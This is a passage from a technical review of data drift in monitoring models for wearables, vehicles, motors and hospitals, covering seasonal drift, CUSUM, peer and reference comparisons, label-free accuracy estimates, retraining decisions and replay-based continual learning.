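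Tests that compare new data with a fixed reference can also mistake a season for a permanent change. In *A Hybrid Framework for Real-Time Data Drift and Anomaly Identification* (2025), the KS test and a test based on the Wasserstein distance raised very many alarms when a signal's mean varied periodically. The population stability index, which compares how many readings fall into each bin, raised very few, but a less sensitive statistic may also miss permanent changes.

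### A resting heart rate in July and in January

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations from day to day, so it can detect a change too slight to stand out in any single reading:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k), with an alarm when S_t is above h

Here x_t is today's reading, m is the reference level, k is an allowance that stops small deviations from adding up, and h is the threshold. The sum starts at 0 and detects only rises, but a second sum with the signs reversed would detect falls.

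As an illustration, suppose that a wearer's resting heart rate is 60 beats a minute in July and 62 in winter, and that k = 0.5 and h = 10. The 2-beat seasonal difference matches the one in the Fitbit study by Quer and colleagues, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives higher winter heart rates as an example of recurring drift.

| Reference level m | Actual heart rate | Daily change in the sum | Result |
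|---|---|---|---|
| 60, from July | 62, an ordinary winter | +1.5 | Alarm on day 7, when the sum reaches 10.5 |
| 62, from winter | 62, an ordinary winter | −0.5, so the sum stays at 0 | No alarm |
| 62, from winter | 64, after a further lasting rise | +1.5 | Alarm on day 7 |

With the July reference, a healthy wearer gets an alarm every winter. Switching to the winter reference prevents this, and the detector still catches a further rise of 2 beats within a week. The winter reference has to be replaced in summer, because if it stays at 62 in July, an illness that raises the wearer's heart rate from 60 to 62 adds nothing to the sum.

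In the table, the heart rate changes to its winter level overnight. If it instead climbs steadily by 2 beats over the about 160 days from late July to early January, the July reference triggers an alarm around day 80, in mid-October, when the heart rate has risen by only 1 beat.

The example also leaves out day-to-day noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of 3 beats, then by a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed readings, k = 0.5 and h = 10 would produce a false alarm about every 36 days, even with the correct reference. Raising k to 1 and h to 17 extends that to about 13 months, but a lasting rise of 2 beats then takes 16 days on average to detect. No choice of k and h can suppress the winter alarm and still catch a lasting rise of the same size, because both raise the readings above the July reference by the same amount.

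### The cost of false alarms

Suppose software tests a signal once a day and raises an alarm when p is below 0.01. If nothing has changed, each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, or 3.65 false alarms a year on average. Twenty independent signals would produce 73 a year, more than one a week. Correlated signals would produce the same average total, but in clusters. Cutting the total to one a year would require lowering the threshold to about p = 0.00014, and real changes would then have to be larger or last longer to raise an alarm.

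Readings in a real signal are rarely independent, so setting the threshold from recordings is safer than using a formula. Tveten and Stakkeland (2025), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, ran their detectors on past data without known faults or drift and set the thresholds to give a chosen number of alarms. They chose five across all the ships in their study, or about one per 11 years of operation, a rate that an operator can judge more easily than a p-value.

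A stricter threshold reduces alarms caused by chance, but winter causes a real change in the data, and collecting more data only makes that change more statistically significant. Telling a season from a permanent change requires a comparison in which the seasonal effect cancels out.

### Comparing with the same season in earlier years

The most direct way to tell a season from a permanent change is to compare this January with previous Januaries. Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2026), in *CESNET-TimeSeries26*, did this with 995 days of internet traffic from Czech universities and other institutions. The data has a strong yearly pattern and covers more than two full years, though it is neither physiological nor from a vehicle. For each year, they used the other years to calculate the expected traffic, then measured how far the actual traffic deviated from it in robust standard units.

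Christmas and the summer holidays, which would set off any detector that compares new data only with recent data, had median deviations of only about 0.5 to 1.2. A partial failure of the measuring equipment in 2024 reached about 3.0, and a change to the wireless network in November 2023 reached about 5.6. The method therefore separated recurring events from one-off ones, though only two one-off events were available to test it. It also used later years to judge earlier ones, which is impossible in live monitoring. A live monitor has no earlier year to compare with in its first year of service, and in its second it has only one, which may have been unusual.

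Forecasting models have a similar problem, because part of a seasonal curve looks the same as a trend. At one university, Koumar and colleagues found that adding a yearly pattern to a model made its forecasts worse unless the training data covered at least one full year. With two years of data, the yearly pattern cut the scaled error from 1.39 to 0.87. Without the pattern, training on two years of data was no better than training on 40 weeks. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) describes a way to estimate a repeating seasonal term and lasting jumps in the mean together, but notes that little research covers several jumps in a seasonal signal.

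Last year's data may also be out of date for other reasons. Koumar and colleagues compared the first year of traffic with the second and, using the KS test, found a significant change in the number of connections for 82.6% of the series. Comparing the same season across years removes the seasonal effect but not the other changes in between, including growth, repairs and ageing.

For a new wearer with no history, a developer could use the average seasonal curve of other users, but it may fit many individuals badly. *Testing the Impact of Intensive, Longitudinal Sampling on Assessments of Statistical Power* reports that night-time heart rate rose on weekends by a median of 3.2 beats per minute in the quarter of participants with the largest rise, but fell by 0.5 in the lowest quarter. If people differ as much in their response to winter, an average correction would cause false alarms for some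 wearers and hide real changes in others.

### Modelling the effect of temperature and load

Another approach is to predict the signal from the conditions that normally drive it and test the residual (observed minus predicted value) for drift. If the model has learned how cooling water affects a motor's temperature, cold water in winter lowers both the observed and predicted temperatures, so the residual stays near zero. This method doesn't need data from the same date in an earlier year, provided the training data cover similar temperatures and loads.

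Tveten and Stakkeland studied 45 electric propulsion motors on 15 ships, using 162 motor-years of measurements. For each motor they trained a model to predict the temperature of the windings from power, speed, torque, the temperatures of the cooling air and water, and how long the motor had been on or off. On several ships the average temperature shifted abruptly. In one example the mean of the residuals moved from zero to about −7 degrees. The cause was maintenance work that had changed how the motors were cooled.

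An offset like this is dangerous because it hides overheating. A motor that runs 7 degrees cooler than predicted has to heat up an extra 7 degrees before its residual looks abnormal. To detect lasting offsets, the researchers used a form of CUSUM that multiplies the average residual since a possible change by the square root of the number of readings since then, so an offset of 7 over one reading gets the same score as an offset of 1 over 49 readings. They counted a change as drift only if it lasted more than a day, since overheating develops within hours. Once the detector found a lasting offset, the software subtracted it from later residuals and left the prediction model unchanged.

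They tested this correction by adding 1,000 simulated overheating faults to the recordings. All the real offsets were negative, so they reversed the sign to create the positive ones.

| Lasting offset | Correction | False alarms | Missed faults | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (real) | None | 4 | 68 | 82 minutes |
| Negative (real) | CUSUM | 9 | 30 | 73 minutes |
| Positive (simulated) | None | 189 | 58 | 65 minutes |
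| Positive (simulated) | CUSUM | 10 | 95 | 72 minutes |

The correction more than halved the number of missed faults for the real offsets. For positive offsets, it removed most false alarms but made the detector miss more faults, because an uncorrected positive offset brings every reading closer to the alarm level. A simple alarm at 130 °C caught every simulated fault with at most one false alarm, but typically only 15 minutes before failure, compared with 42 to 56 minutes for the corrected detector. Tveten and Stakkeland say nobody could have set the simple alarm that low without detailed knowledge of the motors' history.

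Residuals can also miss faults. Cooling-air temperature is one of the model's inputs, so if a failing heat exchanger warms that air, the model may predict a hotter motor and the residual may stay small. A persistent offset can come from a repair, a faulty sensor or a slow fault, so someone has to check the maintenance log. If the software corrects the offset automatically, it may treat a fault that develops over days as normal.

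### Comparing a machine with its peers

Vehicles in the same city share the same weather, so a change caused by winter should appear in all of them and a fault in only one. Rögnvaldsson, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2017), in *Self-monitoring for maintenance of vehicle fleets*, tested this on 19 Volvo city buses in Sweden over four years of normal service. They summarised each bus's daily readings of a signal, such as the coolant gauge, as a histogram and compared the histograms by Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for ones that don't overlap.

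To test a bus, the software finds the most typical histogram among the other buses that week. It then calculates what share of the other buses' histograms are further from the typical one than the tested bus's histogram is. For a normal bus, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. If the average over 30 days is much lower, the bus differs from the fleet.

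The researchers also ran a method that compares each bus with its own past, starting from its first 200 days. It produced very similar curves for different buses and flagged many of them between December and February, which suggests it was detecting winter. The fleet comparison did not have this seasonal pattern, and it also flagged four buses whose cooling fans were running constantly at full speed. This fault used about 5–6% of engine power, and the buses' built-in diagnostics did not cover it.

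Many other deviations had harmless causes. A bus that spent weeks in a heated workshop in winter looked abnormal, and the effect could last up to a month because of the 30-day average. Some buses began to deviate just after they got a new air compressor, possibly because it was stronger than the worn ones in the rest of the fleet. To compare methods, the researchers used an alarm threshold of about p = 0.001, which in theory should flag about 0.1% of normal data. In practice it flagged 10%. Some of those alarms were real faults, but a theoretical false-alarm rate can still be a poor guide to the rate in a working fleet.

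A fleet comparison also assumes that most vehicles are healthy. Fan, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Air Compressor Failures with Echo State Networks*, report that the compressors in these 19 buses had only one failure in their first five years, then began to fail frequently, and that every bus eventually needed a new compressor. If all the compressors wear at the same rate, none stands out because the typical bus is wearing too. The comparison would also miss a software update installed across the whole fleet. Because the method detects differences between machines, it has to be combined with a check on the fleet as a whole.

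For wearables, it makes more sense to compare each wearer's change from their usual level with other wearers' changes over the same weeks than to compare raw values. Resting heart rate varies far more between people than between seasons, so a comparison of raw values would mostly pick out people who are naturally different.

### Comparing with a reference instrument

None of these comparisons can show directly that a sensor is wrong. That requires measuring the same quantity with a more reliable instrument. Yang, Bohlin and Oechtering (2024), in *Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift?*, used data from Dübendorf, Switzerland, where 18 low-cost carbon dioxide sensors stood beside a high-accuracy one from 2017 to 2019. They analysed the 12 sensors with enough data.

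Even with a perfect reference, a rising error does not prove that the sensor has deteriorated. These sensors are less accurate at some temperatures than at others, so a cold month can raise the error of an unchanged sensor. The researchers therefore split the joint distribution of the sensor's infrared signal I, the temperature T and the true concentration Y into two factors:

P(I,T,Y) = P(T,Y) · P(I|T,Y)

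The first factor, P(T,Y), describes the environment. The second describes how the sensor responds to given conditions, so a change in it is instrumental drift. To isolate that drift, they resampled each month's measurements so that every month had the same mix of conditions, spread evenly over 0–20 °C and 400–500 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. If cold readings were three times as common in a month as in this standard mix, each one received a third of the weight.

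Resampling made the most difference in the two winters. Each sensor's largest monthly difference between original and resampled errors averaged 23.2 ppm across the sensors. An engineer who looked only at the original errors could have recalibrated a sensor to fix a problem caused by the weather, possibly making it less accurate in normal conditions.

The method can only correct for measured conditions. Humidity also affects these sensors, but it was not in the model, so its effects were counted as instrumental drift. The 12 sensors drifted in different ways, so checking one against a reference reveals little about the others. Most sensors in service have no permanent reference beside them, though an occasional finger-prick test or a workshop thermometer can serve the same purpose. A reference instrument checks only the sensor, so the model can still make a wrong forecast from a correct glucose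 reading if the patient's metabolism has changed.

### Why input tests cannot reveal concept shift

In a pure concept shift, the correct label for a given input changes but the distribution of inputs does not, so a test on the inputs cannot detect the shift. In the EmoPhone data, for instance, students who slept equally long reported good moods less often in 2022 than in 2021, a difference that a test on sleep duration alone could not have found.

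Even when the inputs change, they don't show how the correct answers have changed. Suppose a garage monitors 100 wheel bearings and flags every one that vibrates strongly. At first, 10 bearings are worn, and 8 of those vibrate strongly, as do 9 of the 90 healthy ones. Later, the number that vibrate strongly rises from 17 to 31. This table gives two possible explanations.

| Situation | Strong vibration | Actually worn | Wrongly flagged or missed |
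|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 17 | 10 | 11 |
| Label shift: more bearings are worn, and worn bearings vibrate as before | 31 | 30 | 13 |
| Covariate shift: strong vibration is more common, but the chance that it means wear is the same | 31 | about 16 | about 18 |

The vibration data are identical in the last two rows, but the number of worn bearings differs by almost a factor of two. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, that without further assumptions, a model's accuracy on new data can be determined from the old labelled data and the new inputs only if these are enough to fix P(Y|X) for the new data. A method that gives the right answer under covariate shift will give a wrong one under label shift, and vice versa. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets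 under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that extra unlabelled inputs describe the inputs more precisely but cannot show which of the possible labellings is true.

Input tests also raise alarms about harmless changes. For example, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, found that a hospital model trained on pre-2018 data lost little or no accuracy in later years, yet conventional drift detectors raised more alarms than the one they propose. A change may be harmless because it affects a signal the model hardly uses, or because it shifts readings within a range the model handles well.

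### Estimating accuracy without labels

Inputs alone don't reveal a model's accuracy, so every label-free estimate depends on an assumption. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which relies on the link between a model's confidence and its errors staying the same after the shift. On labelled validation data, the developer chooses a threshold t so that the share of predictions with confidence below t equals the model's error rate. The estimated error rate on new data is then the share of new predictions below t. For example, if a model has a 10% error rate on validation data and 10% of its predictions there have confidence below 0.7, t is 0.7. If 16% of its winter predictions fall below 0.7, the estimated winter error rate is 16%.

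On image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But a model can give wrong predictions with high confidence after a concept shift, and even a correct estimate of overall accuracy can be misleading. When the engine-temperature sensor in the earlier example read 5 degrees too low, most readings moved further from the alarm level. A confidence score based on that distance would have risen, and so would the estimated accuracy. The higher estimate would have been correct, even though the alarm was now missing half of the faulty readings.

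### Testing only for harmful shifts

A different approach is to ignore changes in the inputs and raise an alarm only when the model's error has risen by more than a tolerable amount. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) does this with labels, which may arrive late. The software keeps a lower confidence bound L_t on the average error since deployment and an upper bound U_0 on the original error, and raises an alarm when

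L_t > U_0 + tolerance

The bounds are valid at all times simultaneously, so the designer can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to, say, 5%, however often the software checks. A daily test at p = 0.01 offers no such guarantee. But the bounds are conservative, and with 1,000 labelled examples from before deployment and a 5% chance that the bound is wrong, a simple version of U_0 is 3.9 percentage points above the measured error.

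Averaging over the whole period since deployment can also delay an alarm. Suppose a model's error is 5% for 300 days and then rises to 10%, and the alarm level is 7%. Even if every error were known exactly, the average would take another 200 days to reach 7%. A safety-relevant system needs a shorter averaging period, such as an average that restarts every month, with the allowed false-alarm rate divided among the restarts. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a method designed to detect the moment of change, whose expected delay is shorter when the harm is larger.

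*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that predicts, from the inputs, where the first model will make large errors. The method raises an alarm when the share of inputs with a high predicted error rises too far. The second model's predictions can be rough. In tests on four tabular datasets, they explained less than 30% of the variation in error but still identified between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. The limit on false alarms holds only if low-error inputs wrongly marked as high-error do not become more common after deployment. The researchers found only small violations of this assumption, but they tested mainly covariate shift, by removing certain groups from the training data and gradually bringing them back. If a concept shift left the inputs unchanged, the predicted errors would not change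 either, so there would be no alarm.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, argue that such assumptions are difficult to validate, and use a small number of true labels instead. Another model, or the deployed model itself, supplies artificial labels for the many unlabelled inputs, and the true labels correct the resulting bias. In the simplest case:

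estimated error = error on unlabelled data according to artificial labels + (true error − error according to artificial labels, both on the labelled data)

Suppose the artificial labels give an error of 4% on 10,000 unlabelled windows. On 100 labelled windows, they give 5% and the true labels give 9%. The corrected estimate is then 4% + (9% − 5%) = 8%. This estimate is correct on average even when the artificial labels are poor, but poor labels make it less precise.

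This method can detect concept shift because it uses current labels, but the labelled windows must be a random sample of current data. A heart monitor's labels may come mostly from wearers who felt ill enough to see a doctor, and a vehicle's labels may come mostly from parts that a mechanic had reason to inspect. Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested their method on images, language models and a telecommunications task, where random samples are easier to obtain. A team that monitors patients or vehicles would have to pay to label some randomly chosen windows, including many in which nothing seems wrong.

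## Deciding when to update a model and on which data

Retraining is only one response to a drift alarm. If a sensor has slipped or an alarm threshold no longer fits, retraining can be slower and riskier than fixing the sensor or threshold directly. When retraining is the right response, engineers still have to choose which recordings to train on and how often to retrain.

### Matching the response to the cause

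Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, give an example from breast screening. After a software update to the X-ray equipment slightly altered the images, an AI system's recall rate (the share of women it would call back for more tests) tripled, although the model had not changed. As a remedy, they describe recalibrating the decision thresholds for each software version, which is much simpler than training a new model.

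| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | The inputs have changed but accuracy on current labels has not | The average may hide a loss in a small group |
| Repair or recalibrate the sensor | A reference instrument shows that the readings are wrong | A model already retrained on the wrong readings will be wrong after the repair |
| Add the missing cause as an input | A measurable condition, such as temperature, explains the change | The training data may not cover the full range of that condition |
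| Keep one model per season | The same conditions return, with enough data for each | Each stored model can be out of date when its season returns |
| Adjust only the output threshold | The model still ranks cases correctly but raises too many or too few alarms | A new threshold cannot restore lost information |
| Retrain on everything | Old labels are still correct and the data can be stored | After permanent drift, old and new labels may contradict each other |
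| Learn continually | Old conditions will return, but storage or privacy limits rule out full retraining | The model may forget, or adapt to a fault |

In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts whether a person with type 1 diabetes will have low glucose within the hour. The data came from 225 adults who wore glucose sensors for about six months. At its usual threshold, the model caught 89.6% of the cases in which glucose fell too low. When the researchers added 20 mg/dL to every reading, the AUROC barely changed, but the model missed many more of these cases.

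The AUROC held up because a constant offset mostly preserves the model's ranking of cases. A lower alarm threshold should therefore recover many of the missed lows. Leung and colleagues class the offset as concept drift that calls for retraining, but if its size is known, subtracting it is simpler and also corrects the glucose value the wearer sees. Wearers replace these sensors every week or two, and the next one may have a different offset, so a model retrained for the old sensor could be wrong within days.

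The model had learned that a sharp fall in glucose often comes before a low. Adding random noise equal to 5% of each reading created false falls, so the model predicted too many lows. The noise also lowered the AUROC, so a new threshold could not fully restore the model's performance.

The size of the change in the inputs was a poor guide to whether the model needed updating. Leung and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. The divergence was 0.042 for periods when wearers' glucose varied a lot and only 0.020 for the dangerous offset. Yet in the variable periods the model caught more lows than usual, with no loss of AUROC, so it was best left unchanged.

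Adding an input is often the easiest way to handle seasonal drift. *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting* (2023) recommends standard seasonal inputs, such as a variable set to 1 in winter and 0 otherwise, or sine and cosine curves that repeat every year. An input that measures the cause of the drift usually works better than the date. For example, an engine model that receives the outdoor temperature can handle a cold snap in October, while one that receives only the month will predict as if the weather were normal for October.

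Keeping one model per season makes sense when the seasons differ too much for a single model. *AiGAS-dEVL-RC* (2025) credits early work by Gomes and colleagues with linking stored models to the context in which each applies, which for a car could be the outdoor temperature. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) describes the seasons as a cycle with incremental drift from each to the next, so software may need to blend two models in spring and autumn. Every stored model also has to be updated after a permanent change. Otherwise, if a garage replaces a sensor in March, the winter model will still be fitted to the old sensor in December.

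Retraining on all data avoids these complications, but Hurtado, Salvati and colleagues (2023), in *Continual learning for predictive maintenance*, warn that it becomes infeasible when data grow exponentially. Data from a fixed fleet grow more slowly. Over five years, monthly retraining on all data processes 1,830 months of recordings in total, compared with 654 if each run uses at most the latest 12 months. For a small model, permanent drift is a bigger concern than the extra computation, because the company may have to relabel or drop everything recorded before a sensor replacement.

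### Whether an update is worth its cost

Many systems retrain whenever they detect drift, without checking whether it harms the model, as Dong, Wang and colleagues point out. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, found that drift detectors recommend retraining far too often when it is expensive. The cost includes staff time, new data and the risk of releasing a new model, as well as computing. They choose the schedule that minimises

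total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the model's error in each period

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. They also prove a rule for when retraining cannot pay. Let T be the number of periods ahead, and let L be the most that the error can differ between models trained one period apart and tested on the same data. The best schedule contains no retraining if

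T − √(α/L) < 1

Suppose an operator plans 12 months ahead and each month of newer training data changes the error by at most 0.1 percentage points, so L is 0.001. Retraining cannot be worthwhile if α is above 0.121, meaning that retraining costs more than getting 12.1% of a month's predictions wrong. Even at a lower cost, retraining may not be worthwhile, because the rule gives only an upper limit on how often to retrain.

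In a safety-relevant system, the errors also need different weights. Counting every error equally would give no reason to act on the engine-temperature sensor that read 5 degrees too low, because overall accuracy rose.

Some drift requires action before anyone can train a new model. Rotalinti and colleagues assess the drift's speed, size, cause and impact. For a sudden, large drift in a system that diagnoses patients or decides who needs urgent care, they suggest measures such as suspending the system while experts investigate. A small, slow drift in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and recalibration during routine maintenance. Leung and colleagues saw small, slow drift in their glucose model, which became only slightly less accurate over the 150 days after an initial training period.

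### How far back the training data should go

A longer training window averages out more noise but includes older recordings that may no longer match current conditions. The simplest case is a model that estimates one number, such as an engine's normal temperature, by averaging the last n daily readings. Suppose the true value drifts by d per day and each reading has independent noise with standard deviation s.

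Averaging n readings reduces the variance of the noise to s²/n. The readings are about n/2 days old on average, so the estimate lags behind the true value by about dn/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this lag:

error = s²/n + d²n²/4

The first term falls as the window grows and the second rises. The error is lowest where its derivative, −s²/n² + d²n/2, is zero:

n = (2s²/d²)^(1/3)

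With s = 5 and d = 0.02, the best window is 50 days. Noise then contributes 0.50 to the squared error and drift contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.75.

| Training window | Squared error, immediate labels | Squared error, labels 30 days late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2.51 | 2.99 |
| 25 days | 1.06 | 1.72 |
| 36 days | 0.82 | 1.62 |
| 50 days | 0.75 | 1.71 |
| 100 days | 1.25 | 2.81 |
| 200 days | 4.13 | 6.89 |

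The best window is shorter when drift is faster, but it shrinks less than proportionally. If the value drifts eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) derives the same scaling for drift that stays below a fixed limit per period. Since engineers rarely know that limit, the paper's method compares the average over each candidate window with the averages over shorter ones. If they differ by more than noise would explain, the longer window probably includes outdated data.

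Complex models need more data than a simple average does. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives a formula for classifiers where the best window also depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a model is. If the VC dimension is eight times as large, the best window is twice as long. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) shows the same trade-off in an experiment with anomaly detectors trained on windows of 100 to 2,000 samples. After a drift, the detector with the longest window adapted more slowly than the one with the shortest, but it ended up more accurate. The final design combines models with windows of different lengths.

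### Late labels

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true answer. For the electric-car models that forecast battery power, this delay was one to three seconds. A worn bearing may go unlabelled until the next inspection, months later.

If labels arrive 30 days late in the example above, the readings in a 50-day window are 55 days old on average instead of 25. The estimate lags by 1.1, and the squared error rises from 0.75 to 1.71. Shortening the window to 36 days, the best choice for this delay, lowers the squared error only to 1.62. Even noise-free readings would leave a squared error of 0.36 if they were all 30 days old. Getting labels sooner, for instance by inspecting a few bearings early, is therefore likely to help more than adjusting the window length.

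Long gaps between updates also increase the error, because the value keeps drifting while the model is in use. With a 50-day window and a 30-day label delay, the average squared error is 1.87 with weekly updates, 2.49 with monthly updates and 6.27 with updates every 120 days. Time spent on testing and approval adds to the delay.

The labels that arrive first can also be misleading. Suppose a model predicts whether a compressor will fail within 60 days. A compressor that fails on day 5 gets its label that day, but one that stays healthy cannot get its label until day 60. If engineers train on every label they have so far, all the labeled windows from the last 59 days will be failures, and the model will greatly overestimate how often compressors fail. They can avoid this by using only windows recorded at least 60 days ago.

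### Why recent data can mislead in a seasonal system

The window formula assumes that data steadily lose relevance with age. Under seasonal drift, recordings become less relevant for about six months and then more relevant again. A car model trained on the last 50 days has no examples of frost when the first cold week arrives, though last January's recordings would have supplied them. Žliobaitė notes that training on a window of recent data generally suits sudden drift, while selecting individual examples from different times suits recurring drift.

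Suppose a wearer's resting heart rate follows a smooth yearly curve, with a difference of 2 beats a minute between summer and winter. In mid-autumn, when the rate changes fastest, the average of the last 50 days lags by 0.4 beats. An average of the 50 days centred on the same date last year is off by less than 0.05 beats, ignoring noise, if nothing permanent has changed. If the wearer has become fitter and their heart rate is now 3 beats lower all year round, last year's average is 3 beats too high and the recent average is much more accurate.

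Combining the two periods handles both kinds of drift, because last year's data supply the seasonal change and the recent data supply the wearer's current level. Software can take the seasonal curve's value on the same date last year, subtract the 50-day average at that date, and add the difference to this year's 50-day average. This works only if the seasonal change is similar each year, and a new wearer has too little data to check this.

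### Scheduled updates and drift alarms

Retraining on a fixed schedule is easy to plan, but it can update a model that is working well or leave a failing one in service for weeks. Retraining in response to a drift alarm should avoid both problems if the alarm is reliable. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared three policies in 3,933 simulated runs: retraining on a schedule, when recent error passed a threshold, or when the drift detector ADWIN found a change in the error. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times.

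When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, retraining on a schedule worked best under abrupt and gradual drift. On synthetic data, scheduled retraining gave higher accuracy after the drift than the alarm-based policies did, by 8.6 percentage points under abrupt drift and 9.8 to 16.0 points under gradual drift. The alarm-based policies did better only when the data kept switching between two states.

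The error-threshold alarm was set at 27%, but the normal error was already 23.8% and fluctuated, so noise triggered most of the permitted retrainings before the drift began. ADWIN missed gradual drift and often left most of its retrainings unused, but in a screening test on fraud data, it used all of them on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

Slow training and release can disrupt a schedule too. In the simulation, retraining could not start until the last retrained model was in service. If retraining is scheduled every 500 steps but training and release take 520, every second retraining is skipped. An operator would have the same problem if approval took longer than the planned interval between updates.

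When the model also learned from every labelled example as it arrived, none of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. However, these experiments used a simple linear model and assumed that every label arrived immediately, which rarely happens with patients or machine faults.

The study also contains no sensor results. Dasari rejected wind-farm data because it did not yield enough separate before-and-after comparisons, and pump data because the model was at least 99.97% accurate before and after artificial drift. The remaining real data came from network traffic and loans, with some drift added artificially. The cap on retrainings also affects the result, since an alarm that uses up the allowed retrainings early cannot trigger another later. Without a cap, false alarms would waste money and testing time but would not prevent later updates.

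### The Toronto hospital study

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that updates triggered by drift worked better than updates at fixed intervals. They used records from 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals. Every 24 hours, a neural network estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks. Its 91 inputs came from laboratory tests, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative records. These are hospital records rather than raw sensor streams, so the settings that worked best in the study may not suit a wearable or a vehicle.

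The researchers trained the model on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020. Because deaths take time to confirm, their drift detector used no labels. It compared recent patients with earlier ones by applying an MMD test to the outputs of a classifier trained on the earlier data. The test used a 14-day window, slightly longer than the average hospital stay, which moved forward one day at a time.

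The detector found no shift for the pandemic period as a whole, but it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. A new high-sensitivity version of a heart-damage test at two hospitals caused no detectable shift. At another hospital, changes in how often two other blood tests were done caused shifts. After one of these changes, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, a drop that monitoring only equipment changes would have missed.

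The researchers compared updating the model at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days with updating it when the detector triggered an update. The triggered updates used either recent data or all data collected so far. The researchers got the best results by updating every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, with a detection threshold of p = 0.01 and 1,000 hospital stays in each test. Using all patients worked better than using only those for whom the model had been correct or had predicted death.

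The paper's methods section suggests another reading of these settings. The fixed intervals it lists go up to only 60 days, while the amounts of recent data go up to 270 days. The 120 days may therefore be the amount of training data, and the 60 days an allowance for late labels. The paper also reports that longer training periods led to catastrophic forgetting and overfitting. "Longer" probably means more passes through the same data, since the researchers tuned the number of passes.

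The paper reports that triggered updating raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with a model that was never updated. This gain is implausibly large because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model's AUROC for the main diagnostic groups was between 0.75 and 0.87. Even if the updated model scored 0.87, the unchanged one would have scored 0.43, worse than guessing. The figure needs checking against the study's supplement before anyone relies on it.

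Differences in study design may explain the conflict with Dasari's results. Dasari's study limited the number of retrainings and used alarms that monitored prediction errors, while the Toronto detector monitored model outputs. The Toronto schedules also updated the model as often as weekly, giving it more chances to forget. The researchers also appear to have tuned the triggered method on the same 18 months they used to evaluate it, which would make it look better than it is.

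For a wearable or a vehicle, a sensible compromise is to test the deployed model on newly labeled data at fixed intervals, and to test it early if a drift detector raises an alarm. A false alarm then leads to one extra test instead of an unnecessary update, and if the detector misses a real change, the next scheduled test can still reveal it.

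## Updating with labelled data without losing old skills

Once engineers have labels for the new conditions and a reason to retrain, joint training on all old and new data is usually the safest choice. Continual-learning methods are for teams that can't do this because of privacy constraints or limited storage or on-board computing. Each method keeps something in place of the full old data, such as a sample of old examples, the old weights, the old model's outputs, or a separate set of weights for each condition.

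### Why fine-tuning forgets

Training reduces a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Fine-tuning uses only the loss on the new data, and each step changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that loss.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w. Winter training set it to 2, and its loss on summer data is (w − 5)². Fine-tuning on summer data alone ignores the winter loss and moves w to 5. The winter loss then rises from 0 to 18 if it is 2(w − 2)², but only to 0.45 if it is 0.05(w − 2)². Forgetting therefore depends on how far each weight moves and how sensitive the old loss is to that weight.

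A real network has thousands of weights or more, and *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) points out that many different settings of the weights perform equally well. A network with spare weights therefore probably has settings close to its old ones that work well on the new data, but nothing steers fine-tuning towards them.

### Replay

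Replay mixes stored examples of earlier data into training on new data. In the version that Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) tested in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, the software takes 10 new examples and 10 randomly chosen stored ones at each step, and makes one update from all 20. In effect, it minimises

loss on new examples + loss on stored examples

If the store held every past example, replay would amount to joint training, as *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) notes. With a smaller store, the software has to choose which examples to keep. Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of a stream even when the stream's length is not known in advance. The first m examples fill the store's m slots. After that, the software keeps the nth example with probability m/n and, if it does, overwrites a random slot.

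This gives every past example the same chance of being in the store. Before the nth example arrives, each earlier one is in the store with probability m/(n − 1). If it is there, it remains after the nth step with probability 1 − (m/n)(1/m), which equals (n − 1)/n. Multiplying the two gives m/n. After 100,000 windows, a store with 1,000 slots holds any given window with a probability of 1%.

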